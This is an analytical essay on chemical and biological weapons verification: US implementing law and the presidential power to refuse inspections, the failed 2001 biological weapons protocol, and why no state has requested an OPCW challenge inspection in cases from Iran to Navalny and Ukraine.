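The conditions bound the President, but a statute was needed for companies and courts. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* became law that October. It repeats the conditions' rules on warrants and samples, and adds protections for owners. An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, while officials from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies are barred from joining. This reassures companies that a treaty inspection will not turn into a pollution case. Unless the treaty requires it, inspectors may not examine data on prices, research, staff or patents.

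Under the treaty, the OPCW is not liable for leaks, but the Act lets a company that loses a trade secret to an inspector sue the US government, which may not plead sovereign immunity. Once the company has made a basic case, the government has to disprove it. Any inspector whose conduct costs the government money in this way faces American sanctions for at least ten years.

Section 307, a single sentence, lets the President deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security. The only limit in it is the opening phrase, "Consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons". It covers both routine and challenge inspections, and it does not require him to offer inspectors an alternative. It is still in force as section 6727 of title 22 of the U.S. Code.

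Suppose another member state alleges that a private warehouse in Ohio is storing nerve agent, and requests an inspection based on satellite images and an informer. Under the Act, the inspection would proceed roughly as follows.

1. The State Department, which acts as the national authority for the treaty, must authorise the inspection. The President can stop it at this point.

2. The government gives the owner written notice that includes the evidence the accusing state has supplied. It can choose when to do this, so it need not warn a suspect early.

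3. The government asks for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason".

4. If the owner refuses, the government may go to a federal judge without the owner present. It must show probable cause from the other state's evidence and its own. The accusing state may not want to reveal its informer, and the images alone may not be enough.

5. If the judge grants the warrant, the inspectors enter with an FBI agent. They can have samples analysed on the site or at a laboratory in the United States.

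The treaty leaves time for much of this, because the inspected state has up to 108 hours before it must give access to an undeclared site. The fourth step is the main obstacle, because an American judge must apply a standard of proof and the treaty sets none for a challenge inspection. The warrant rule has less effect on routine inspections, since a judge must promptly issue a warrant if the government shows that the visit follows the treaty's rules.

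### Duties and reservations

A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or alters part of a treaty as it applies to itself. Article XXII bans reservations to the treaty's articles, and any reservations to its annexes that conflict with the treaty's object and purpose. The Senate objected to this ban. In Condition 1, it required Clinton to inform all other members that it claimed the right to attach reservations anyway, and in Condition 17 it told American negotiators not to accept such a ban again. But the Senate attached no reservations. The White House described the conditions as binding between the Senate and the President, not as amendments to the treaty.

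Under a general rule of international law, a state cannot excuse a breach of a treaty by citing its own legislation. The American rules therefore do not change what the United States owes other members, though they may affect what it does in practice.

| American rule | Treaty duty it touches | What the treaty allows |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative warrant if an owner refuses a routine inspection | Open declared plants to inspectors | Little conflict, since a judge must issue the warrant if the visit follows the treaty's rules |
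| Criminal warrant if an owner refuses a challenge inspection | Allow as much access as possible to any site | A state may respect its constitution, but must offer inspectors an alternative |
| No samples sent abroad | Let inspectors send samples to laboratories chosen by the OPCW | No exception for a state that wants to keep samples at home |
| President may deny an inspection | Accept any challenge inspection that the Executive Council does not stop | A state may protect secrets inside a site, but may not refuse the inspection |
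| Half of contribution withheld after a leak | Pay an assessed share of the OPCW's costs | No exception for leaks |

Under the rule on samples, a laboratory in the United States would have to identify any suspicious residue that inspectors found at an American site. If the result cleared the United States, few of the governments that had suspected a violation would believe it.

Section 307 conflicts with the treaty most directly. Managed access protects secrets inside a site, but Section 307 lets the President keep inspectors out altogether, which the treaty does not allow any member to do.

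### The price of consent

Helms took comfort that the Senate's work had made the treaty "much less harmful than it would have been". On a harsher reading, he and his allies took much of the force out of the American promise. The United States agreed to inspections anywhere, then gave an owner, a judge and the President ways to prevent one. Pilon had predicted something similar from the other side of the argument, when he warned that a version of the treaty that complied with the Constitution would not serve its purpose.

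Another reading is that the conditions weakened a promise the United States would not otherwise have made. The treaty's supporters could not find 67 votes in September 1996, but 74 senators voted for it seven months later. Clinton and Lott settled the warrant condition on the day the Senate agreed to hold a vote, which suggests that the condition was part of the bargain. If the United States had not joined, inspectors could not have visited American plants at all.

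The second reading fits the 28 conditions better, though it is hard to prove for any single condition. Lott's public reasons concerned military advice, other states' misuse of the treaty and American credibility, and he did not single out inspections at home. The approaching deadline and Dole's change of mind also helped. The administration gave up little by accepting most of the warrant rule, because its own draft law already required warrants.

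The Senate consented to the treaty without giving the President a power to refuse inspections. That power, in section 307 of the implementing law, is not among the Senate's 28 conditions, and Congress enacted it 18 months after the United States had ratified. Supporters needed an implementing law and may have accepted section 307 to get one. Section 307 supports the charge that the United States hollowed out the treaty more than any other provision does, especially at military sites. The government itself can usually consent to entry there, so the President's decision matters more than a judge's.

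Even so, section 307 may add less than it appears to. Any president could physically keep inspectors out, whether or not a statute allowed it, and the OPCW cannot force its way in. The section makes a refusal legal under US law and signals in advance that the United States might refuse. But a refusal would still do political damage abroad, because the inspectors would report it.

The conditions did not stop other governments from joining. According to Leklem, twelve more, including China and South Korea, deposited their ratifications in the four days between the American ratification and the treaty's entry into force. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, welcomed the Senate's vote without mentioning the conditions. Nobody has requested a challenge inspection, so other members have had no presidential refusal to protest.

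The risk that other governments will copy section 307 is a more lasting problem than their protests against it, because the treaty gives every member the same rights. If another government adopted a similar law and used it to turn inspectors away from a suspected weapons plant, the United States could rightly call that a violation, but its own law would make the complaint less convincing. Condition 13 adds to the difficulty because it may require a president to demand an inspection abroad that American law would let him refuse at home.

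## The biological weapons protocol that failed in 2001

In 2001, three years after Congress let the President refuse chemical inspections, the United States rejected inspections for biological weapons altogether. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans these weapons but does not provide for inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol, a supplementary treaty, to add inspections, modeled mainly on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many of the same governments had already accepted chemical inspections, so the protocol's failure helps to show what had made those inspections acceptable.

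### Six years of talks

Under the 1972 convention, a member that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. In 1979 anthrax broke out near a secret Soviet weapons facility at Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and President Yeltsin did not admit to offensive biological work there until 1992. In *The BWC Protocol* (2004), Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, attributes the later protocol talks to revelations about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes and to the example of the new chemical treaty.

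American officials doubted from the start that anyone could verify a biological ban. In 1991 they blocked negotiations and agreed only to a study by government experts, who examined 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to medical examinations (Pearson 1997, *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*). The Clinton administration shared these doubts but thought that more openness could still deter cheating.

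In 1994 the members set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, which decided by consensus. Its mandate made competing demands, calling for measures that covered "all relevant facilities and activities" but were also "as non-intrusive as possible" (Dando and Whitby, 2024). Russia had insisted on adding definitions of the convention's terms, and developing countries on adding trade and scientific cooperation. After six years the draft was still full of disputed passages, so on 30 March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, issued a 210-page compromise known as the chairman's text.

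### Visits and investigations in the chairman's text

Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* describes a new organisation of about 250 people that would have collected declarations, visited sites and investigated accusations. Member states would have declared their biodefence programmes (work on protecting people against germ weapons) and their highest-security laboratories every year. They would have declared other sites only above certain limits. For example, a laboratory one step down in security would have had to be declared only if it was larger than 100 square metres and did specified work, such as making vaccines or genetically modifying listed germs (Pearson, Dando and Sims, *The Composite Protocol Text*, 2001).

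The organisation could have made at most 120 visits a year worldwide. Between half and three-quarters would have been "transparency visits" to declared sites picked at random. Each state with declared sites would have received at least two transparency visits in five years and no more than seven in any one year. The host would have had 14 days' notice, against the 48 or 120 hours that chemical plants get. The team would have had at most four members, and only the host could have operated the cameras. Certain production plants, including those making drugs and antibiotics, would have been exempt until at least the protocol's first review conference.

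A member that thought another had left a suspicious vaccine plant out of its declaration would first have had to write to that government and then meet with it. If doubts remained, the organisation's director-general could have suggested a visit. If the government did not offer one within 21 days, the 51-member council could have voted to impose one with seven days' notice, so inspectors would have arrived at least four weeks after the suggestion.

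For direct accusations, members could have requested an investigation of a facility. The time limits were almost the same as for a chemical challenge inspection, but the 108 hours for giving access would have run from the notice rather than the team's arrival. The host would also have made the final decision on access and could have refused to let investigators take samples. "Field investigations" of a suspected attack or an unusual outbreak of disease could have lasted 30 days. The council would have voted on whether an investigation went ahead, under a voting rule that varied with the accusation.

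| Accusation | Council vote |
|---|---|
| Forbidden work at a facility | Goes ahead only if a majority votes for it |
| Germ attack on the accuser's own territory | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it |
| Germ attack on another member's territory | Goes ahead unless a majority votes to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak on the accuser's own territory | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote to stop it |
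| Suspicious outbreak on another member's territory | Goes ahead only if a majority votes for it |

The first row shows the biggest difference from the chemical treaty, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Under the protocol, a state that suspected a germ factory, or another leak like the one at Sverdlovsk, would have had to win a majority vote for an investigation, which meant 26 votes if the count covered the whole council.

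### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the Ad Hoc Group that his government was "unable to support the current text, even with changes". The State Department published his speech as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He argued mainly that the protocol would not catch or deter cheats. He said the United States alone had relevant facilities "in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands", and that they changed often. If it had 5,000, the protocol's maximum of seven random visits a year would have reached about one site in 700.

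He called the chemical model "seriously flawed" for biological weapons. Only a limited number of plants make the precursors of chemical weapons, and the precursors are toxic and corrosive enough to require recognisable equipment. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. He said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give "useful, accurate, or complete information".

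Bookkeeping that would reveal missing thiodiglycol at an ink plant is also less useful for biological agents. Bacteria that double every half hour multiply a thousandfold in five hours if their nutrients last, so a thief or a weapons maker needs to divert only a trace.

Mahley also argued that the protocol put secrets at risk. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any participant, and declaring all of it would expose sensitive work. Exempting parts of it would let other states hide work under the same exemptions. Companies could lose information as ordinary as the layout of a plant's equipment or its capacity, which shows the size of its market. Companies that used all the protections the text allowed might look guilty. He added that the Senate would probably not approve the text and that some delegations were using the talks to attack export controls.

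In *An Impractical Protocol*, Alan Zelicoff, an American delegate until 1999, reports that the United States ran mock inspections at vaccine plants, university laboratories and biodefence sites from 1994 to 1996, using inspectors who did not know the sites. In these exercises, only investigations of an alleged attack could reliably confirm or rule out a violation. After general visits, inspectors were less confident that a legal facility was legal than before they arrived. A vaccine plant does almost everything a weapons plant does except fill weapons. Laboratories also rarely keep central records of their organisms, so honest declarations contain errors that look like lies.

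The West German experience at an ammunition depot in 1989 was the opposite, with inspectors satisfied within hours. But Zelicoff opposed the protocol, and he concedes that the exercises were far from exhaustive. The exercises are better evidence that visits can raise false suspicions than of how often visits would miss a real programme.

### The drug industry

The trade association of the large American drug companies feared the loss of confidential information, unfair damage to its members' reputations, and costly new regulation. It wanted any monitoring system to be based on due process and a presumption of innocence. American chemical companies had faced similar risks to their secrets, but they had seen inspections as a way to repair a bad reputation. Drug companies had better reputations to protect, and if the mock inspections were a reliable guide, a visit might not clear them of suspicion.

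Microbes also make trade secrets harder to protect. A company's product may depend on a particular strain, and anyone who takes a living sample can grow more of it. The chairman's text therefore allowed no sampling during visits. Rosenberg, defending the protocol in the article *Allergic Reaction*, wrote that the text met all the essential concerns about confidentiality that American industry had expressed. By the summer of 2001 the industry's associations were avoiding taking a position on the text.

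European drug companies, many of them part of the same multinationals as American ones, had helped their governments form policies supporting the protocol. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg thought American companies would have cooperated too if Washington had asked, and accused officials of encouraging the companies' objections as cover for the government's own. The European example makes her view plausible. It suggests at least that the nature of their business did not force drug companies to oppose the protocol.

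### The defenders' reply

Rosenberg argued that Washington was judging the protocol by a standard it was never meant to meet. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that the United States had never expected a verifiable treaty and wanted more openness, which could complicate cheating. Rosenberg cited Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who thought that a government seeking germ weapons would prefer to hide the work in a commercial plant. If the government had to declare the plant and might receive visits there, it would have to build a secret site instead, at greater risk and expense.

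MacEachin's argument is sound, but the exemption for drug plants weakened it, because some of the commercial sites best suited to hiding weapons work would have been exempt from random visits. Rosenberg blamed Washington for this kind of gap. American negotiators had insisted on exempting biodefence sites and opposed declaring production plants other than vaccine makers, then complained that the text missed relevant facilities. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) add in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* that the United States had submitted only about 16 of more than 450 working papers, while Britain had submitted 44.

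The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not refute Mahley's claim that even a much stronger protocol would have failed. The best evidence on this claim comes from Iraq in the 1990s, where UN inspectors could go anywhere without notice. Zelicoff stresses that the inspectors' own directors lamented how much of Iraq's biological programme the inspections had missed. Rosenberg replies that the inspectors were quick to spot inconsistencies and work out which questions to ask, even when proof was hard to get.

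The two accounts are compatible. Intrusive inspections in Iraq raised well-founded suspicions but had trouble resolving them. Iraq was already under suspicion, however, while most transparency visits would have gone to compliant sites, where poor records and odd equipment are common and are therefore weak evidence of a violation.

Mahley's case was weaker on secrecy. Rosenberg points out that the protocol text was less intrusive than the chemical treaty, which already covered many of the same sites. Rosenberg also notes that other countries had reported 12 trial visits, all of which concluded that hosts could protect confidential information. Mahley had testified in 2000 that chemical inspections had shown the same. Visits under the protocol would have posed a modest threat to American secrets, because the four visitors had to give two weeks' notice and could not take samples, and only the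 host could use the camera.

### Other governments and the blame

When the last session opened on 23 July 2001, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks supported finishing the protocol based on the chairman's text, according to Pearson and colleagues. In *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, Whitehair and Brugger quote an official close to the talks as saying that the United States was the only country that did not support it.

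Some of this support was recent. The Acronym Institute (2001), a British disarmament group, reported that China, Cuba, Iran, Indonesia, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka had made a joint statement on the status of the two drafts on 4 May. According to Ward, the statement called for a return to the old disputed draft. China and Iran wanted an end to export controls they considered discriminatory, including those of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate limits on sales of sensitive materials. Russia wanted definitions and permitted quantities of germs, which Ward suspected would legalise weapons work, and it opposed investigations of outbreaks. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on national security grounds.

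Ward concludes that the talks were already doomed and that Washington was a "convenient scapegoat" for states that wanted to hide their own part in the failure. He had an interest in defending his government, but people who disagreed with him about the protocol noticed the same behaviour. Rosenberg wrote before the rejection that critics such as China and Iran were using American silence as a shield. The Acronym Institute reported suspicions that some delegations had endorsed the text to "score cheap points" because they expected Washington to block it.

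Governments could endorse a text that was about to fail without having to accept its obligations, so the July speeches are poor evidence of what they would have signed. This does not prove Ward's claim that the talks would have failed anyway. By his own account, China and several developing countries had also attacked the chairman's compromise in the chemical talks, won concessions and let the treaty through. He thought the dissatisfaction in 2001 was far greater, but *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001) describes the spring session as ending in applause. On 25 July India, another critic of export controls, still hoped to finish a protocol "in keeping with our 1994 mandate" (Sood, 2001, *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood*).

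After Mahley's speech most countries were unwilling to continue without the United States. They could not even agree on a final report, because they disagreed over whether it should blame Washington.

### The chemical and biological cases compared

| | Chemical treaty | Biological protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Era | Concluded in 1992, just after the Cold War | Negotiated from 1995 to 2001, with Russia still under suspicion |
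| What members gained | A ban on possession, the destruction of stockpiles, and inspections | Inspections only, since the ban dated from 1972 |
| Military value | Washington was already giving up most of its stock | Washington had renounced these weapons in 1969, but a few kilograms could kill thousands |
| Industry | American chemical associations lobbied for the treaty | American drug makers were wary, and European ones cooperated |
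| Telling legal from illegal work | Possible in part, through listed chemicals, tonnages and recognisable plants | Very hard, because legal plants look much like weapons plants |
| Trials | Several governments reported that hosts could protect secrets | Twelve foreign trials went well, but American mock inspections bred false suspicion |

The end of the Cold War was not enough by itself to make inspections acceptable. The US Senate consented to chemical inspections in April 1997, while the United States was resisting inspections in the biological talks. The difficulty of detecting violations did not turn every government against inspections either. British and German officials faced the same difficulty as the Americans and wanted a stronger protocol. They had smaller biodefence programmes to protect and, unlike the Americans, did not insist that inspectors be more likely than not to catch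 a violation.

The second row of the table may matter most. A government that rejected chemical inspections risked losing the ban on chemical weapons, and with it the destruction of other countries' stockpiles, whereas in 2001 the United States could reject the protocol and still keep the existing ban on biological weapons.

Two cases cannot establish this, because they differ in almost every row. They are also not independent, since negotiators copied much of the protocol from the chemical treaty. Both outcomes depended on American politics at the time. The Senate would probably have rejected the chemical treaty in September 1996. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Clinton's White House, wrote that his administration would have "embraced" the protocol, while Colin Powell, Bush's Secretary of State, said Clinton's administration would probably have rejected it,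 according to Whitehair and Brugger. If Harris was right, the United States might have supported the protocol had the 2000 election gone the other way.

### Attempts since 2001

The Democratic Obama administration also left the protocol out of its strategy for the convention, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol* (2009). This counts against Rosenberg's view that the Bush administration's real motive was an ideological dislike of treaties, or at least shows that other American objections remained after Bush left office.

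In 2022 members of the convention set up a new working group to strengthen it. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists seven subjects in the group's mandate, including "compliance and verification" and international cooperation. The Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate also covered both, so governments can again delay progress on one to win concessions on the other. The members stated that the new group left the 1994 mandate untouched. The Ad Hoc Group still exists in law but has not met since August 2001.

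Some proposals are less ambitious than the chairman's text. Kazakhstan (2024) suggested an international agency whose founding statute could have a verification annex with both binding and voluntary measures. Part of the annex might consist of the information about biological activities that members already exchange.

The working group had not settled the matter by its eighth session, in early 2026. Delegations had agreed on some passages of a draft decision but were still negotiating it, according to CBW Events.

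## Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

Unlike the biological protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets an accuser send inspectors without winning a vote, yet no member has requested a challenge inspection. The Director-General confirmed this to the Executive Council on 7 July 2025, in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*. This seems not to have changed since. An early 2026 explainer by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, describes the mechanism as never used. When members met in The Hague that November, Britain called for other measures against Russia.

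Members have had plenty of suspicions. In the decade to 2025, the Secretariat sent special missions to Syria, Ukraine, Germany, Britain, Iraq and Malaysia over the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals as weapons, but under powers other than challenge inspection. No state has requested an "investigation of alleged use" either, in which inspectors examine a reported attack.

### Iran

At the first review conference in 2003, the United States publicly accused Iran of violating the treaty. In November 2018 the US ambassador to the OPCW told members that Iran had never declared a plant for filling chemical weapons, or the munitions it had sent to Libya in the 1980s. Iran denied the accusations. Much of the 2018 accusation concerned the distant past, and inspectors visiting a site cannot find shells that were removed from it thirty years earlier.

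But the United States also had a current suspect. In December 2020 it sanctioned an Iranian organisation, the Shahid Meisami Group, alleging that it tested and produced chemical agents. In June 2025, during Israel's air campaign against Iran, attacks hit the group's site at Karaj. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025), the site stood next to a declared facility and a laboratory that the OPCW had approved to analyse samples. The site was undeclared, so the Secretariat had no mandate to inspect it, but an American request for a challenge inspection would have provided that mandate. Israel could not have made the request, because it signed the treaty but never ratified it.

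Condition 13 of the Senate's 1997 resolution can require the President to seek a challenge inspection abroad, but it has never led to a request. The requirement applies only if the President formally finds that a violation threatens American security.

### Syria, 2013–2018

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a nerve agent attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. The Executive Council's decision of 27 September 2013, which the UN Security Council backed, set a timetable for destroying Syria's weapons and told inspectors to visit any other site that a member identified as part of the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General judged the visit unwarranted. A government that suspected a particular Syrian building therefore had another way to send inspectors there. A challenge inspection would have added fixed deadlines but required a formal accusation.

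Chemical attacks continued after Syria had given up its declared stockpile. In 2014 the Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether attackers had used chemicals, but not to identify the attackers. From 2015 a joint UN-OPCW team could name who was responsible, until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let the Secretariat identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Its investigators have since blamed the Syrian armed forces in four reports, the latest from January 2026, and Islamic State in one, according to the OPCW (2026).

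These teams mostly studied victims, witnesses, munitions and soil from places that had been attacked. A challenge inspection would instead have checked whether a particular site held or made anything illegal.

### Salisbury and Navalny

In March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. It later killed Dawn Sturgess, a British woman who was accidentally exposed to it. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit, in which the Secretariat sends experts to a member that requests help. Germany asked for the same help in 2020, when doctors in Berlin were treating the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. In both cases the Secretariat confirmed that the poison was a Novichok agent but did not formally find Russia in violation, as Meduza notes.

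An invitation was simpler because the samples were in Britain and Germany, and the visit required no accusation and no negotiation with Moscow. But the experts could not go to Russia, where any evidence of who had made the poison would have been.

In October 2021, 45 states used the treaty's clarification procedure to send Russia written questions about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, which it had ten days to answer (Quinn 2021, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*). Two days later, Russia sent its own request to Britain, Germany, France and Sweden. Russia's Permanent Representation to the OPCW then circulated a critique of their replies, *Assessment of the Responses of the United Kingdom, Germany, France, and Sweden* (2021). In April 2022, the European Union was still calling for substantive answers from Russia, in a statement circulated by the OPCW.

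Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. On 14 February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that laboratories had found the toxin epibatidine in samples from his body. Three weeks later they sent Russia four questions through the chair of the OPCW's Executive Council. They asked how the toxin had reached Navalny, what Russia had done to identify those responsible, how long it had run a weapons programme based on epibatidine, and why it had not declared the programme (France's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, *Déclaration de la France prononcée par la délégation française*, 2026). The last two questions presupposed Russia's guilt, so Russia could hardly answer them without confessing or rejecting the premise.

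Russia replied on 13 March, within the ten-day deadline, and France sent a further note on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The French note came 60 days after the original request, which may be because the treaty lets a state whose doubts remain unresolved after that period ask for a special session of all members. In July the Russian ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, said that Moscow had answered on time and in the same style as its opponents' request. He complained that they wanted an admission of guilt instead of an explanation, according to RIA Novosti's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026).

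Germany's deputy representative went further than the written questions and told the Council that Russia had developed a second undeclared chemical weapons programme in addition to Novichok (Korczynski, 2026, *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*). He asked for answers under Article IX but did not propose an inspection.

Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that an inspection would probably achieve little. He thought the toxin came from an ordinary chemical laboratory, whose staff could easily remove the traces before inspectors arrived. The five governments would also have needed to know which laboratory to name.

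### Ukraine

Ukraine has much more evidence, most of it from the battlefield. Its government counts 14,189 Russian attacks with hazardous chemicals since February 2023, after which 3,664 soldiers sought medical help, according to UA.News' *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy* (2026). These are one side's wartime claims, and Russia denies them and accuses Ukraine in turn. The OPCW has confirmed far fewer incidents.

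By July 2025 the Secretariat had made three technical assistance visits to Ukraine. The third concerned an attack on a border guard post in February 2025. Ukrainian investigators gave the visiting experts seven samples, including two grenade shells, and two laboratories found CS, a tear gas that police may use but armies may not use as a method of warfare. The experts verified that nobody had tampered with the samples since their collection, but did not say who had launched the grenades.

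On 7 July 2025 Ukraine asked the Director-General to help create an independent mechanism for identifying the perpetrators. The Secretariat told Ukraine to raise the idea with the other members. The same day a Russian vice-minister requested a technical assistance visit to receive samples that Russia said it had collected in Ukraine.

Ukraine ran its own investigation instead, with advice from the Secretariat. The 2018 decision on Syria had also allowed the Secretariat to lend expertise to any member investigating chemical weapons use on its own territory, and by March 2026 the Secretariat had agreed to help Ukraine, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Ukraine released its national report, on a single attack near the village of Illinka in September 2024, on 17 November 2026. Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia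 used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, reports that this was the first investigation to tie the tear gas to Russian forces, partly through a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel. The investigators also traced the grenades to a Russian state arms manufacturer and from there to a military arsenal, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*.

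Ukraine could have asked for a challenge inspection of that manufacturer. Inspectors would probably have found tear gas, and Russia could have replied that the grenades were for its police. Delivery records might have disproved that, but Russia would have controlled them. Eight days after the report, 34 countries and the European Union called for the OPCW's mechanisms to identify the perpetrators, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. Britain called independent identification the "necessary next step" in its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

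States have shown a similar reluctance over Sudan. In June 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania sent Sudan formal questions about alleged chemical attacks, and Britain has since urged Sudan to finish its own investigation.

| Case | What governments used | Where the OPCW could look | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, from 2003 | Public accusations and sanctions | Declared sites only | Whether Iran has undeclared sites |
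| Syria, 2013–2018 | A special Council decision and a Fact-Finding Mission | Declared sites, sites that members named, evidence from attacks | What Syria had left out of its declaration |
| Salisbury, 2018 | Technical assistance visit | Britain | Who made the poison, and where |
| Navalny, 2020 | Technical assistance visit, then written questions | Germany | Who made the poison, and where |
| Navalny, 2024 | Written questions | Nowhere in Russia | Whether Russia has an epibatidine programme |
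| Ukraine, to 2026 | Three technical assistance visits and a national investigation | Ukraine | The OPCW's own finding on who was responsible |

### Why accusers hold back

The procedure itself does not explain why no state has requested a challenge inspection. Russia would have needed 31 of the Executive Council's 41 votes to block an inspection, and it would have had little hope of getting them. It lost its own seat on the Council in 2023 and failed to regain one in 2024, 2025 and 2026. In the November 2026 election it won 46 votes, while Poland received 117 and Estonia 111.

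One common explanation is that a request exposes intelligence, because the requesting state must say what information led to its suspicion. The accused state would then learn something about how that information was obtained. Meduza suggests that this concern shaped the response to Navalny's death. A complaint to the UN Security Council under the biological weapons treaty would have had to include all possible evidence, and Russian officials had said they wanted to see the laboratory results. In their statement, the five governments announced action only under the chemical treaty.

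The argument about protecting sources is weaker for a challenge inspection, because the treaty sets no standard of proof and a government could submit little evidence. But inspectors have only 84 hours inside the perimeter and depend on the requesting state to tell them where to look. A government that withholds information to protect its sources therefore makes a successful search less likely.

Retaliation is another concern. Russia answered the 45 states' questions with its own within two days, and its request for a technical assistance visit arrived on the day of Ukraine's proposal. These replies required little more than paperwork from the other side. A retaliatory inspection of an American or British weapons laboratory would be a much greater burden, and an American president who used his power under domestic law to refuse it would weaken his country's case against Russia. Small states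 without secret weapons sites have less to fear, but none of them has requested a challenge inspection either.

Governments may worry most about a search that finds nothing. Suppose observers think there is an 80 per cent chance that a state is cheating, and inspectors would find proof at a guilty site one time in five. If the search fails, the chance of cheating should fall only to about 76 per cent, because inspectors would usually have missed the evidence anyway. If they would find proof four times in five, it should fall to 44 per cent. A few grams of poison are hard to find, so a failed search for them is weak evidence of innocence. The accused government would still present the result as proof of innocence, and few people outside the OPCW would work out how little it showed.

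Fear of giving offence may also deter a state from challenging a friendly or neutral neighbour, but it doesn't explain the recent cases. Germany accused Russia of two illegal weapons programmes in a formal session of the Council, so it had already accepted most of the political consequences of making an accusation.

The European governments also had little to gain. If inspectors proved a violation, the members could suspend some of Russia's rights, but only the Security Council could impose binding measures, and Russia has a veto there. The governments that already believed Russia guilty did not need the proof. Ukraine wanted the OPCW to name the attackers, which an inspection of a Russian factory might not have done. The small chance of finding anything and the limited use of a finding seem to explain the lack of a request against Russia better than fear of retaliation does. They explain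 the lack of a request against Iran less well, because Washington had a named site and Iran has no veto.

### Readiness

The Secretariat still prepares for a request. In the year to mid-2025, 11 new inspectors completed their basic training, 16 people attended a workshop on challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use, and 13 inspectors practised such missions in Slovakia with live chemical agents. The Secretariat also runs a round-the-clock situation centre and keeps equipment ready to ship. But no one there has carried out a real challenge inspection, and most inspectors must leave after seven years. In 2024 members allowed the Director-General to rehire former inspectors, partly to keep their experience.

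Member states have prepared less well. The treaty requires each of the 193 to make standing arrangements for inspectors, and the OPCW counted how many had done so by 31 May 2025.

| Arrangement | Members that had made it | Members that had not |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year, multiple-entry visas for inspectors, or no visa requirement | 144 (some had only promised the visas) | 49, of which 29 gave visas for a year or less |
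| Named points of entry | 142 | 51 |
| Radio frequencies for inspectors | 86 (some had only set conditions or explained how to obtain them) | 107 |

Only 51 members had given a permanent clearance number for unscheduled aircraft, though others had offered annual numbers or a faster procedure. These gaps matter because the treaty's 108-hour limit for granting access starts only when the inspectors land. A government that took a week to issue a visa would be in breach, but it could delay the inspectors by longer than that limit. The figures probably reflect neglect more than resistance, since a government that expected to be inspected could easily name an airport in advance.

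Money became a more serious constraint in 2026. By November the OPCW was short about €20 million, a quarter of its €83 million budget, and had spent an €8 million reserve. As of October the United States had paid only a fifth of its €17 million share, Gregory Koblentz, an American expert on chemical and biological weapons, told Reuters (The Straits Times, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). If it paid no more before the November meeting, the remaining €13.6 million would make up about two-thirds of the shortfall. The State Department declined to discuss specific payments but said it valued both the OPCW's mission and the efficient use of its budget (HeadTopics, *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因*, 2026).

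The planned December pause covered deployments to Syria and other operations. Koblentz expected the funding shortage to prevent new investigations in Ukraine and Sudan. A challenge inspection is a treaty duty, so the Secretariat could not lawfully decline one for lack of funds. But a request in December would come just after the organisation had told its divisions to stop operational work.

### What Syria's declaration left out

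The fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 gave inspectors a rare chance to compare a government's declaration with what it had kept. They had long reported that Syria's first declaration was neither accurate nor complete. By July 2025 the Director-General had "no doubt" that the former authorities had continuously tried to mislead the Secretariat.

Syria had declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons, but information the OPCW has since received points to more than 100 others that may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions that Assad's government had hidden, and the new government has handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.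 Syria amended its declaration in June, but 19 of the 26 issues that the Secretariat had raised about the declaration remained unresolved at the end of that month, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. In August Syria destroyed 42 munitions under OPCW supervision.

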